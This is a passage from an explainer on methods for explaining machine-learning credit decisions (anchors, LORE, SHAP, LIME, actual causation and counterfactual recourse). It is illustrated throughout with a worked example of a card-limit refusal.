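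The search estimates a rule's precision from a sample, so the guarantee is only probable. It accepts a rule when the estimate gives about 95% confidence that the precision is high enough.

For one model that predicts whether loans will go bad, the method produced the anchor "FICO score at most 649, so bad loan". (FICO is an American credit score.) For an applicant with a mid-range score, the anchor also needed a condition on loan size. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors for three models on loans not used to produce them. Where an anchor applied, it predicted the model's decision correctly in 97% to nearly 100% of cases, but the average anchor applied to only 17% to 29% of the loans. On data about released prisoners, the average anchor applied to between 1% and 7% of cases.

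"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" also reports a study in which 26 students predicted a model's decisions on new cases, answering "I don't know" unless they were very confident. On income data, students who had seen one anchor were right every time they made a prediction, compared with 68% of the time for students who had seen one LIME explanation. But the anchor group made predictions in only 43% of cases, compared with 89% for the LIME group. Being able to tell when an anchor's rule doesn't apply is an advantage, but a single anchor leaves many cases unexplained.

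Anchors are least helpful for borderline decisions, which are often the ones people dispute. In one example, the model gave a person a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including the person's race, sex, age range and occupation. Such a rule shows little more than that the case is borderline. A rule that repeats every detail of the case always qualifies as an anchor. Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor can be uninformative, meaning that it rules out no decision functions beyond those the decision itself already rules out.

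### Anchors for Alex

One possible anchor for Alex is "utilisation at least 60% and at least 3 open loans, so refuse". It is always true of the bank's system. Even with a perfect payment rate, such an applicant could score at most 80 − 30 − 12 = 38, which is below 40. The precision is therefore 100%, however the method generates the altered cases. Yet the system contains no such rule, and other rules describe Alex's refusal equally well:

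| Conditions for refusal | Highest possible score | Always true? | Covers Cara? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation at least 60%, at least 3 loans | 38 | Yes | No |
| Utilisation at least 57%, at least 3 loans | 39.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Payment rate at most 90%, utilisation at least 60%, at least 1 loan | 38 | Yes | No |
| Utilisation at least 60% | 50 | No | No |

The third rule includes Alex's payment rate and the first two don't, although the payment rate counted towards the score in the same way whichever rule the bank sends. The fourth rule has exceptions, but it would still qualify as an anchor if those exceptions made up no more than 5% of the altered cases. It would have greater coverage than the first rule, so the method would select it instead.

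The 60% figure is Alex's own utilisation and isn't a limit in the bank's system either. The method might have used that figure because it divides each numerical input into ranges before the search starts. If Alex took 60% for a limit and reduced utilisation to 59%, the score would rise to 30.5 and the bank would refuse again. An anchor gives conditions sufficient for the refusal, so failing to meet them doesn't guarantee approval.

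### LORE

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, designed a method called LORE that also produces rules for the opposite decision. It fits a small decision tree to the system's behaviour near the case:

1. Make many copies of the case. Swap values between copies, change some values at random, and keep the results that are close to the original and receive the same decision. Repeat this for ten rounds.
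2. Do the same again, this time keeping nearby cases that receive the opposite decision. The two groups together contain about 1,000 cases.
3. Train a decision tree to predict the system's decisions on these cases.
4. Follow the original case through the tree. The conditions along its path form the factual rule.
5. Find the paths that lead to the opposite decision, and keep those on which the case fails the fewest conditions. These are the counterfactual rules.

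In one of the paper's examples, the system denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The factual rule is "age at most 25, clerk, income at most 900, so deny". Four paths in the tree lead to approval. LORE keeps the two where the applicant fails only one condition and drops the two where the applicant fails two. One of the remaining paths requires an income above 900, and the other requires a different job.

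Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three datasets about income, credit and reoffending. The tree's prediction matched the system's decision on the original case 96% of the time. The counterfactual rules were much less reliable. When the researchers changed a case just enough to satisfy one, the two matched only 59% of the time. A rejected applicant who followed such a rule could easily be rejected again.

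For example, with three loans and a payment rate of 90%, Alex needs a utilisation of 40% or less for approval. Suppose the tree, which was fitted to only a sample of cases, puts the dividing line at 43%. LORE suggests the smallest sufficient change, so it would suggest exactly 43%, but under the bank's rule Alex would get 38.5 points and be refused again. A tree that is nearly right everywhere can still lead to bad advice, because LORE's suggestions lie right next to the dividing line, where small errors matter most.

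Fitted rules can also differ between methods and between runs. For one applicant in a German credit dataset, LORE's rule included the credit history, the amount, the applicant's housing and the absence of other debtors, while the anchor included the credit history and the duration of the loan. Guidotti and colleagues ran both methods ten times on the same cases and measured how far the inputs named in the rules overlapped, from 0 (no inputs in common) to 1 (identical inputs). For one type of model on the German data, the overlap was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for anchors. An applicant who asked twice could therefore get two different rules for the same decision by the same system.

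Later researchers found practical faults in LORE. *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024) reports that the software occasionally returns no rule and can produce impossible ones, in which an input such as a job belongs to two categories at once. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), which proposes a competing method, criticises LORE's rules as overcomplicated and inconsistent with the SHAP values for the same case. The inconsistency is a weaker objection than it sounds, because a rule gives conditions that lead to a decision, while SHAP values measure how much each input contributed to it.

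### Checking applied and fitted rules

Anyone who knows which rule was applied can compare it directly with a law or policy. Suppose the bank's lending policy limits the deduction for open loans to 10 points. The scoring rule took 12 points from Alex, so it breaks the policy. With a 10-point deduction, Alex would have scored 32 and still been refused, but the bank has to correct the rule, and other customers may have lost out because of it.

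The same check can fail with a fitted rule. Suppose the policy also requires the bank to consider every applicant's payment history. The bank does so by giving up to 80 points for the payment rate, but even 80 points aren't enough for the applicants covered by the anchor "utilisation at least 60% and at least 3 loans, so refuse". The anchor therefore leaves out payment history, and seems to show a violation. If Alex complained about the anchor, the bank could truthfully reply that it has no such rule.

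Ribeiro and colleagues call anchors faithful by construction, meaning that an anchor matches the model's outputs wherever it applies. But even an anchor that is always true can be unfaithful in the stricter sense, which concerns how the system reached its decision. It can still be useful, as Alex's anchor is in showing that a better payment record alone will not be enough, which is easy to miss in the scoring formula.

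A rule taken from a decision tree can be applied or fitted. It is applied if the bank uses the tree to make its decisions, and fitted if the tree only imitates the bank's model, as in LORE. If an explanation doesn't say which kind of rule it gives, the applicant can't tell what a mistake in the rule means. A mistake in an applied rule is a mistake in the bank's decision-making, while a mistake in a fitted rule may only be a fault of the explainer.

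Fitted rules are better for raising suspicions about a model than for confirming or dismissing them. Ribeiro and colleagues found that one anchor for a model predicting rearrest included being male and black, and they concluded that it would be unfair to use the model for bail decisions. An investigator could check whether race affects the predictions by changing only the race in a number of cases and running them through the model again. If race were missing from an anchor, that would be much weaker evidence that the model ignores it, since the payment rate is missing from Alex's anchor but still counted towards the score.

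## Which inputs and circumstances counted?

In increasing detail, an explanation can list the data the system used, give the weight of each item in the decision, or show how the system used each item. For Alex, the list is payment rate, card utilisation and open loans. A more detailed explanation adds that utilisation lowered the score most, by 10 points compared with the average applicant. A full explanation adds that each percentage point of utilisation lowers the score by half a point and that an increase requires a score of 40.

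Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, divide such explanations into two classes. "Attribute identity" explanations identify the inputs a system used, while "attribute use" explanations also describe how it used them. Explanations that include information about decision boundaries, the points at which the decision changes, generally belong to the second class. Examples include decision trees and chains of rules. Sheh and Monteath place statistics on which inputs were most important, such as a list of weights, in the first class.

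"−10 points" is more than a name, but it gives no target and doesn't show whether high utilisation counts against everyone or only against people with several loans. Sheh and Monteath think much of the dispute over whether neural networks are explainable arises because some researchers are satisfied once they can name the important inputs.

### Calculating a feature attribution

A feature attribution is easy to calculate for a rule like the bank's, which adds up a separate term for each input:

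contribution = weight × (value in this case − value at the reference point)

With the average applicant as the reference point, Alex's contributions are:

- Payment rate: 0.8 × (90 − 95) = −4
- Card utilisation: −0.5 × (60 − 40) = −10
- Open loans: −4 × (3 − 2) = −4

They add up to −18, which takes the average applicant's 48 down to Alex's 30.

Many models have no separate term for each input, because the effect of one input depends on another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a function that multiplies two inputs. Both inputs are 0 at the reference point and 1 in the case being explained, so the output rises from 0 to 1. If the inputs change one at a time, the output stays at 0 until both have changed, so whichever input changes last seems to account for the whole increase.

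Shapley values settle this by averaging over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its players. With d inputs, the contribution of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the function's output when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in output when i becomes known too. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. In the multiplication example, each input gets all the credit in one order and none in the other, so each gets 0.5.

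Shapley proved that no other formula meets four conditions:

- The contributions add up to the total difference.
- Interchangeable inputs get equal contributions.
- An input that never changes the output gets zero.
- If a function is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

SHAP applies this formula to machine-learning models. An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of inputs, which means 8 values for Alex's three inputs but more than a million for 20. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 inputs, although there is a faster exact method for models made of decision trees. For other models, SHAP software usually uses a sample of the sets.

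### What it means to leave out an input

Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other people and averages the results. Günther and colleagues give the two most common ways of doing this, where E stands for an average over people:

- Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. The missing values come from all applicants.
- Observational: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]. The missing values come only from applicants who match the case on the known inputs.

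The interventional version gives Alex the same −4, −10 and −4 as before, because under a linear rule the average score of all applicants equals the score of the average applicant. The observational version can differ if the inputs are related. Suppose customers with three loans use 50% of their limit on average, customers who use 60% have 2.5 loans on average, and payment rates are unrelated to both.

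If only Alex's three loans are known, the average score falls from 48 to 39. The extra loan accounts for 4 of these points, and the higher utilisation that tends to go with it accounts for 5. If only Alex's utilisation is known, the average falls to 36. With both known, it is 34. Loans therefore lower the score by 9 points if they are added first and by 2 if they are added second, an average of 5.5. The same calculation gives 8.5 points for utilisation. The total is still 14, but loans now account for more of it and utilisation for less.

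The observational version can assign a contribution to an input that the rule ignores. If younger customers tended to have higher utilisation, it could assign one to Alex's age, although age isn't in the formula. The interventional version avoids this, but it may run the model on combinations of inputs that no real customer has.

Researchers disagree about which version to use. According to Sarpong and Commey, one group recommends the interventional version for almost everything, arguing that the observational version confuses association with causation. Another group prefers the observational version for risk management, because the unrealistic combinations in the interventional version can produce implausibly large contributions. The interventional version is better for Alex, who wants to know what the bank's rule did. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who reports Shapley values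 at least say which version they used.

### LIME's local linear fit

The simple model that LIME fits around a case is usually linear. LIME chooses this model, g, to minimise:

Σ closeness(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

Here z is an altered copy of the case, and copies closer to the original count more. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

For the bank's rule, the coefficients would be the weights in the scoring formula. Utilisation has the smallest coefficient but made the largest contribution to Alex's score. This can happen because a coefficient gives the effect of one more unit, and one more loan is a much bigger step than one more percentage point. Multiplying each coefficient by Alex's distance from the average applicant (−5 points, 20 points and 1 loan) gives the contributions of −4, −10 and −4 again.

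The software's settings can change what the coefficients mean. Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that LIME's standard software divides each numerical input into four ranges by default. A coefficient then describes the effect of an input being in a certain range, such as utilisation between 45% and 65%.

### The reference point

The next table repeats the calculation for Alex with four reference points. The average approved applicant has a payment rate of 98%, a utilisation of 30% and one open loan.

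| Reference point | Score there | Payment rate | Card utilisation | Open loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 48 | −4 | −10 | −4 |
| Average approved applicant | 59.4 | −6.4 | −15 | −8 |
| Cara | 32.6 | −1.6 | −1 | 0 |
| All inputs at zero | 0 | +72 | −30 | −12 |

Every row adds up to Alex's score of 30, and nothing about Alex or the system changes from one row to the next. Payment rate and open loans count equally in the first row, but open loans take off more points than payment rate in the second. Compared with Cara, Alex's biggest disadvantage is payment rate. In the last row it is a large advantage, because the comparison is with someone who never pays on time. That row has the same figures as the trace of Alex's score.

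All four rows are correct answers to different questions. "Utilisation: −10" is short for "10 points lower than if Alex had used 40% of the limit, like the average applicant". Alex can't interpret the number without that reference point, so the explanation has to include it. The bank could print the reference values and their score next to the contributions.

No baseline is obviously neutral. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about tabular data, where switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change an attribution. Even zero can carry information, such as the fact that a person has no open loans.

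Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit records to measure how the choice of comparison group affects the explanation of a refusal. They compared each refused applicant with two sets of 50 applicants who had only just passed, one picked at random and the other made up of those most similar to the refused applicant. The leading factor differed between the two comparisons for 32% of refused applicants. Errors in the trained model mattered much less, since replacing it with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed the leading factor for only about 7%.

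One refused applicant had a recent, seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available card limit. The randomly chosen comparison group also used 53% on average, but only about half of them had any overdue accounts. Overdue accounts were therefore the leading factor, and card use counted slightly in the applicant's favour. In the group more similar to the applicant, everyone had overdue accounts but used only 27% of their limits, so card use became the leading factor. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change between the two comparisons was unusually large. The official commentary on US credit rules describes comparisons both with applicants who just passed and with all applicants, so a lender has some freedom over which reason comes first.

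Using different reference points for different people can also make a model look discriminatory. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) considers two similar people from different groups, with incomes of 60 and 62. If both are compared with the first group's average of 50, their incomes are 10 and 12 above it, and the contributions of income are similar. If an auditor instead compares the second person with the second group's average of, say, 40, that person's income is 22 above the reference. Most of the gap between the two explanations then comes from the group averages, even if the model treats both people alike.

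### Circumstances outside the inputs

Contextual explanations, as Chari and colleagues define them, can cover the user, the situation or the wider environment. For a credit decision, this could include the date, the lending policy in force or outside data the bank consulted. In the researchers' study of a diabetes support system, clinicians needed contextual or everyday explanations more than half the time. The study was small, and its first part was a session with three specialists.

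Attribution methods can't report a circumstance unless someone recorded it as an input. The contributions of the recorded inputs always add up to the whole difference from the reference point, so none of it can be attributed to anything else. Suppose the bank raised the required score from 30 to 40 in June. Alex's score of 30 would have been high enough in May but not in June. The inputs' contributions to that score would have been −4, −10 and −4 in both months, so the attribution would not show that the new policy caused the refusal.

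The bank could solve this by treating the required score as a fourth input and explaining the margin above or below it. The average applicant was 18 points above the requirement in May, and Alex is 10 points below the new one. Of the 28 points between them, the original three inputs account for 18 and the policy change for 10. This works only if the reference point dates from before the change, because applicants from June face the same requirement as Alex and its contribution would be zero.

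Circumstances can also affect a decision by changing an input. Alex's utilisation might be 60% because of an emergency repair, or because the bank read the balance the day before a card payment. Utilisation contributes −10 either way. If the explanation included the date of the reading, Alex could at least notice that the balance was unrepresentative.

In an example from Sheh and Monteath, someone asks a service robot why it went the long way around a building. It answers that Fred told it last week to go that way. An attribution based on the robot's current sensor readings would omit Fred's instruction, which is what the person needs to know.

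Explanations also usually omit how an organisation prepared its data. Patel trained a model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then replaced their ages with the midpoints of age ranges without retraining it. In one version, everyone aged 44 or over was entered as 67. Patel tried six ways of dividing the ages, each time using SHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people. In all six, the contribution SHAP assigned to age changed by more than it normally varied between runs. LIME's did so in only two, partly because its results varied more between runs.

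The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. The ranking of the inputs barely changed, so a reader who looked only at the ranking would lose little. SHAP's numbers changed because the model received a different age, and were therefore not errors. But Patel points out that such choices are rarely recorded next to the explanation, so a reader who sees "age" will probably assume it means the person's actual age.

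### Disagreement between attribution methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Almost all routinely applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They counted different top inputs, a different order or opposite signs as disagreement. Twenty-four thought that numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they didn't expect the numbers to match.

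Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. On a dataset that described 4,937 criminal defendants with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

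Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreements are evidence about a model only if the methods use the same reference point and the same way of leaving out inputs. Otherwise they may just reflect those choices. Alex's payment rate, for example, contributes −4 or +72 depending on the reference point, and both figures are right. Different reference points could also explain what one of the data scientists in the 2022 interviews called a clear disagreement, in which one method counted a bankruptcy towards a loan refusal and another counted it against the refusal. Sarpong and Commey's argument is a good reason to be careful when comparing methods, but it is little help to an applicant who receives one list of factors and doesn't know how the bank produced it.

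A single method can give different explanations of the same decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same models and people. In one example, a neural network predicts with high confidence that an applicant is a bad credit risk. In the first run, the top three factors are the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration. In the second, they are savings, the applicant's checking account and credit history.

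The two runs differ mainly because the software fills in missing inputs from a random sample of other people. Hwang and colleagues used samples of 100, which is common in SHAP's own tutorials. On one large credit dataset, the leading factor for the same person differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs on this kind of network. The problem was much smaller on the German credit data, where the usual leading factor stayed first in about 96% of runs. The contributions themselves usually changed little, but a small change can reorder inputs whose contributions are almost equal. A bank that reports only a ranking doesn't show how close they were.

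A fixed summary of the training data makes the results more consistent, but it also changes the reference point. On the same large dataset, the top three factors calculated this way often differed from those based on the full training data. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread. Alex's case doesn't need this, because eight values of v(S) give an exact answer.

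Recent work also finds that LIME and SHAP differ on credit models. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) applied both to a model trained on data from about 32,600 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs, but the model had only 17 inputs, so two random selections of ten would share about six. The order of the inputs agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order.

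Pratama and Tseng's system rescales the two sets of scores and averages them, which they hope will cancel out each method's quirks. This could reduce random error, but the two scores measure different things, and their average measures neither. A LIME coefficient describes how steeply the output changes near the applicant, while a SHAP value describes the applicant's distance from a reference group in terms of the output.

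## What caused the outcome, and what would have changed it?

Compared with the average applicant, Alex loses 4 points for payment rate and 4 for open loans, so a feature attribution ranks the two equally. But with no open loans, Alex would score 42 and the bank would approve the increase, while a perfect payment record would bring the score only to 38, which is too low for approval. A causal explanation has to capture this difference because it concerns what made the outcome turn out one way rather than another.

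### Causes in the decision function and causes in the world

The statement "Alex's card utilisation caused the refusal" is about the bank's rule, and anyone can check it by changing the 60% and running the rule again. Rerunning the rule can't confirm that high utilisation causes people to default, which is a claim about borrowers. The bank may deduct points for utilisation because heavy borrowing on a card leads to default, because something else such as losing a job causes both, or for no good reason.

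*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) illustrates the difference with someone who trusts Capricorns more than other people. If a Capricorn had been born in another month, this person would have trusted them less. That statement correctly describes the person's beliefs, even though birthdays have no effect on honesty.

Causes in the world also explain why the inputs have the values they do. In an example from *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025), gender affects a loan decision through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the person is. Someone might consider only the effect through salary legitimate. To examine that effect alone, Halpern and Pass change gender and let salary change with it, but hold perceived reliability at its actual value.

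Suppose a lender's software takes only salary and a reliability rating as inputs. Nobody could detect the influence of gender by changing these inputs one at a time, because gender isn't one of them. Detecting it requires a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each variable that depends on others, showing how it depends on them.

### Actual causes

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about what caused a particular event. The cause of a particular event is called an actual cause, and an explanation of Alex's refusal needs to give one.

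Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Card utilisation passes this test because the bank would have approved the increase if utilisation had been 40%. The three open loans also pass. The payment rate fails because even a rate of 100% would not have led to approval.

The test gives the wrong answer when there is a back-up cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. Her throw therefore fails the test, but most people would still say she broke the bottle.

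Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a definition that handles such cases. In Halpern's 2015 version, one or more facts are an actual cause of an outcome if they meet three conditions:

- The facts and the outcome both occurred.
- If the facts had been different in some way, the outcome would not have occurred. In testing this, it is permissible to hold other variables at the values they actually had.
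- No smaller part of these facts meets the second condition. (Without this, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing could together be the cause of a fire.)

The second condition, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, is that the outcome φ would not happen if the candidate cause X had another value x′ and the variables W kept their actual values w. For Suzy, W is whether Billy's rock hits the intact bottle. It didn't, so with that held fixed, the bottle would survive if Suzy didn't throw.

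A bank could also have a back-up cause, in which case what caused a refusal may differ from what would have changed it. Suppose a loan officer reviews every application that reaches 40 points and would have turned Alex down as well. The officer never saw Alex's application because its score was too low. If we hold fixed the fact that the officer didn't refuse, a score of 40 leads to approval, so the low score is an actual cause of the bank's refusal. But a letter telling Alex that a utilisation of 40% would have led to approval would be false, because the officer would then have refused.

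Without the officer, the payment rate is not part of any actual cause. Improving both the payment rate and utilisation could lead to approval, but lowering utilisation is enough by itself, so the third condition excludes the payment rate. A list of actual causes can therefore omit an input that counted towards the score.

The answer also depends on the causal model. Halpern and Pearl point out in the first part of *Causes and Explanations* (2005) that C can cause E in one model but not in a closely related one. Suppose the bank raised the required score from 30 to 40 in June. The increase is an actual cause of Alex's refusal in a model that includes the required score as a variable, but not in one that fixes it at 40. A bank that builds its own causal model can therefore leave its policies out of the explanation.

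Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation has changed several times. They published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005 after a counterexample, and more counterexamples followed. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and that one can show only that it is useful.

### Causal chains in a strategy game

A causal chain is a path of causes from one event to another. Alex's might run from an emergency repair to a larger card balance, a utilisation of 60%, a score of 30 and finally the refusal. The bank's rule accounts only for the score and the refusal.

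Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, used causal chains to explain programs that learn by trial and error, including one that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Such a program learns which action to take in each situation but doesn't learn a model of how the game works. The researchers therefore built a separate one, which they call an action-influence model:

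1. They draw a graph of which variables affect which others. For StarCraft II, it has nine variables, such as the number of enemy buildings destroyed, and each arrow belongs to one of four actions.
2. While the program practises, they fit equations to the recorded play to estimate how much each action changes each variable.
3. To explain why the program took an action, the software follows the arrows from that action to the variables that earn a reward. It reports only the first and last links of the chain, to keep the answer short.
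4. To explain why the program did not take another action, it works out the chain for that action too and reports where the two differ.

In one example, a user asks why the program built a supply depot, which lets a player support more units, instead of barracks. The program had one depot, but the best number in the model is three. The software's answer is that more depots are desirable because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

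Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online and split into four equal groups. Participants first watched clips of the program playing, with whatever explanations their group received. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the program would do next, scoring 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

| Explanation | Average score (out of 16) |
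|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Which variable the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The group with the simpler causal chains did significantly better than the bottom two groups, but the group with the detailed chains did not. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people who only watched the clips learned very little. The causal explanations did not significantly increase trust in the program, and the researchers say the program may simply not be a trustworthy player.

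Better predictions don't prove that the explanations were faithful, because the chains describe how actions affect the game, and the program could have chosen an action for some other reason. In a separate test, the action-influence model predicted the StarCraft program's next action about 95% of the time, which is reassuring, but only 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker. Someone also has to draw the graph by hand. That is manageable for a game with nine variables, but a lender would have to know what causes what in its customers' finances.

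### Foils and the choice of causes

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* argues that showing someone a causal chain is not enough to explain an event, because people rarely want all of its causes. They select one or two from a possibly unlimited number. For example, most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops, even though the causes of a physical event go back to the Big Bang.

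The foil, or expected outcome, helps narrow the choice of causes. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving it closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. A good contrastive explanation mentions only what differs between the actual outcome and the foil, so the explainer doesn't need to know every cause.

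A foil can be another outcome for the same person, the outcome for someone else, or the outcome at another time. Alex's question therefore has several correct answers:

- Why did the bank refuse the increase and not approve it? Because utilisation was above 40%, or because Alex had three open loans.
- Why did the bank refuse Alex when the average applicant would qualify? Because Alex has a higher utilisation, a worse payment record and one more loan, which is the comparison that a feature attribution makes.
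- Why did it refuse in June when the same application would have succeeded in May? Because it had raised the required score.

People often ask "why?" without stating the foil. When a rejected applicant asks, the bank can safely assume the foil is approval. But an applicant who has just heard that a colleague with similar finances got an increase may want the second answer, and the bank would have to ask which foil they mean.

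Whether a fact explains an outcome also depends on what the listener already knows. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation as a fact that is not yet known for certain but would be an actual cause if true. Halpern and Pass repeat an example about Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer. His years of work with asbestos don't explain the illness to someone who already knows about them. Alex knows about the loans, so mentioning them is useful only if it also shows that the bank counts them.

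People also tend to focus on recent and unusual events when they imagine how things could have gone differently. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, built this tendency into software that explains the behaviour of smart homes. When the outcome the user wanted could have come about in several ways, the software favours those that undo something recent or unusual. It also favours those that require few changes and have few side effects.

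The explainer has a lot of freedom in choosing which causes to name. The bank could truthfully name either utilisation or the loans, and Alex would probably work on whichever it named. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation could be better if the aim is to get people to do something positive. A company could use the same reasoning to excuse a misleading letter.

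### The closest input with a different output

In a counterfactual example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough to get the loan. The lender doesn't have to disclose its model, and the applicant doesn't have to understand it. This helps explain why the EU's Court of Justice has since suggested similar content for explanations.

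Many changed inputs would reverse a decision, and Wachter and colleagues look for the one closest to the real case. If x is the real case, x′ the changed one and y′ the desired output, they solve:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving away from the real case. The method starts with random values for x′ and minimises the sum. It then increases λ, which increases the penalty for missing the desired output, and minimises again, repeating until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Different starting values can lead to different counterfactuals.

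The distance d adds up the changes to all the inputs:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, shows how far a typical person is from the median on input k. Dividing by it lets us compare a percentage point of utilisation with a loan. Adding up absolute rather than squared differences also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few inputs.

Suppose the typical deviations among the bank's customers are 4 percentage points for payment rate, 15 for utilisation and one loan. Lowering Alex's utilisation by 20 points, to 40%, is a distance of 20/15, or about 1.3, and closing all three loans is a distance of 3, so the method would return a utilisation of 40%. If the typical deviation for utilisation were only 5 points, the same reduction would be a distance of 4, and closing the loans would be the smaller change. Which change is "closest" therefore depends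 on how other customers differ from one another, not on what Alex would find easiest.

A poorly chosen distance can also produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. Using plain squared distances, they got counterfactuals with earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the formula above, the earlier grades stayed the same and the exam score changed for all five students. Race also changed, but only for the two Black students, which showed that the network's predictions depended on it. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of what the prediction depends on.

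*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports that researchers have proposed over 100 methods for generating counterfactuals. It refers to a survey by Karimi and colleagues of "algorithmic recourse", the field that looks for changes a person could make to get a better decision. Closeness to the person's actual case is now only one of several requirements. A counterfactual should also be plausible, meaning that such a person could exist, and actionable, meaning that the applicant can make the change. Several counterfactuals offered together should be diverse, so that someone who can't follow one may be able to follow another. Of two well-known methods, FACE concentrates on realistic changes and DiCE on diversity.

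Alex's options look like this:

| Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lower utilisation to 40% | 40 | Approved |
| Close all three loans | 42 | Approved |
| Close one loan and lower utilisation to 48% | 40 | Approved |
| Close two loans | 38 | Refused |
| Raise the payment rate to 100% | 38 | Refused |

Trapp and colleagues divide changes into those the user can make directly, those the user can bring about only indirectly, and those nobody can control, such as the weather. Alex can pay down the card directly, but the payment rate can improve only over time, and it may never reach 100% because the late payments have already happened.

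### Why a counterfactual is not yet advice

"You would have been approved with no open loans" is true of the bank's rule if the other inputs stay the same, but in reality they may change. If Alex closes the three loans by moving the debt to the card, utilisation might rise to 75%. The score would then be 72 − 37.5 − 0 = 34.5, and the bank would refuse again. With no loans, the score reaches 40 only if utilisation is at most 64%.

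The other counterfactual can fail in the same way. If Alex takes out a new loan to bring utilisation down to 40%, Alex will have four open loans, and the score will be 72 − 20 − 16 = 36.

A causal model of Alex's finances can test an action like this in advance. Suppose the three loans are of equal size, so that moving one to the card adds 5 percentage points to utilisation:

utilisation = 60 + 5 × loans moved to the card

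open loans = 3 − loans moved to the card

Putting these equations into the bank's rule gives:

score = 30 + 1.5 × loans moved to the card

Each loan moved to the card therefore adds 1.5 points to the score, and moving all three adds only 4.5 of the 10 points Alex needs. If Alex pays off the loans from savings instead, utilisation stays at 60%, each loan adds 4 points, and closing all three is enough. Both plans lead to zero open loans, so a counterfactual based only on the number of loans can't distinguish them. Recourse methods based on a causal model search for actions that still work once their side effects are included, not just for inputs that would have worked.

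Setting a variable in a causal model changes only the variables that depend on it. Halpern and Pass contrast this with "backtracking", in which a person imagines a different past that would have led to the change. If Alex's utilisation had been 40%, perhaps that would have been because there was no emergency repair, and then Alex might not have taken out the third loan either. People do reason like this about causes, but Alex can't undo the repair, so advice should be based on what paying down the card now would change.

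Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method naively assumes that inputs are independent. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also note that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for errors, and an error in one entry need not affect the others. The second argument is sound. If Alex's utilisation was really 40% and the bank recorded it as 60%, the simple counterfactual shows that correcting the mistake would reverse the decision. But this doesn't help an applicant who has to change their actual circumstances rather than correct the record.

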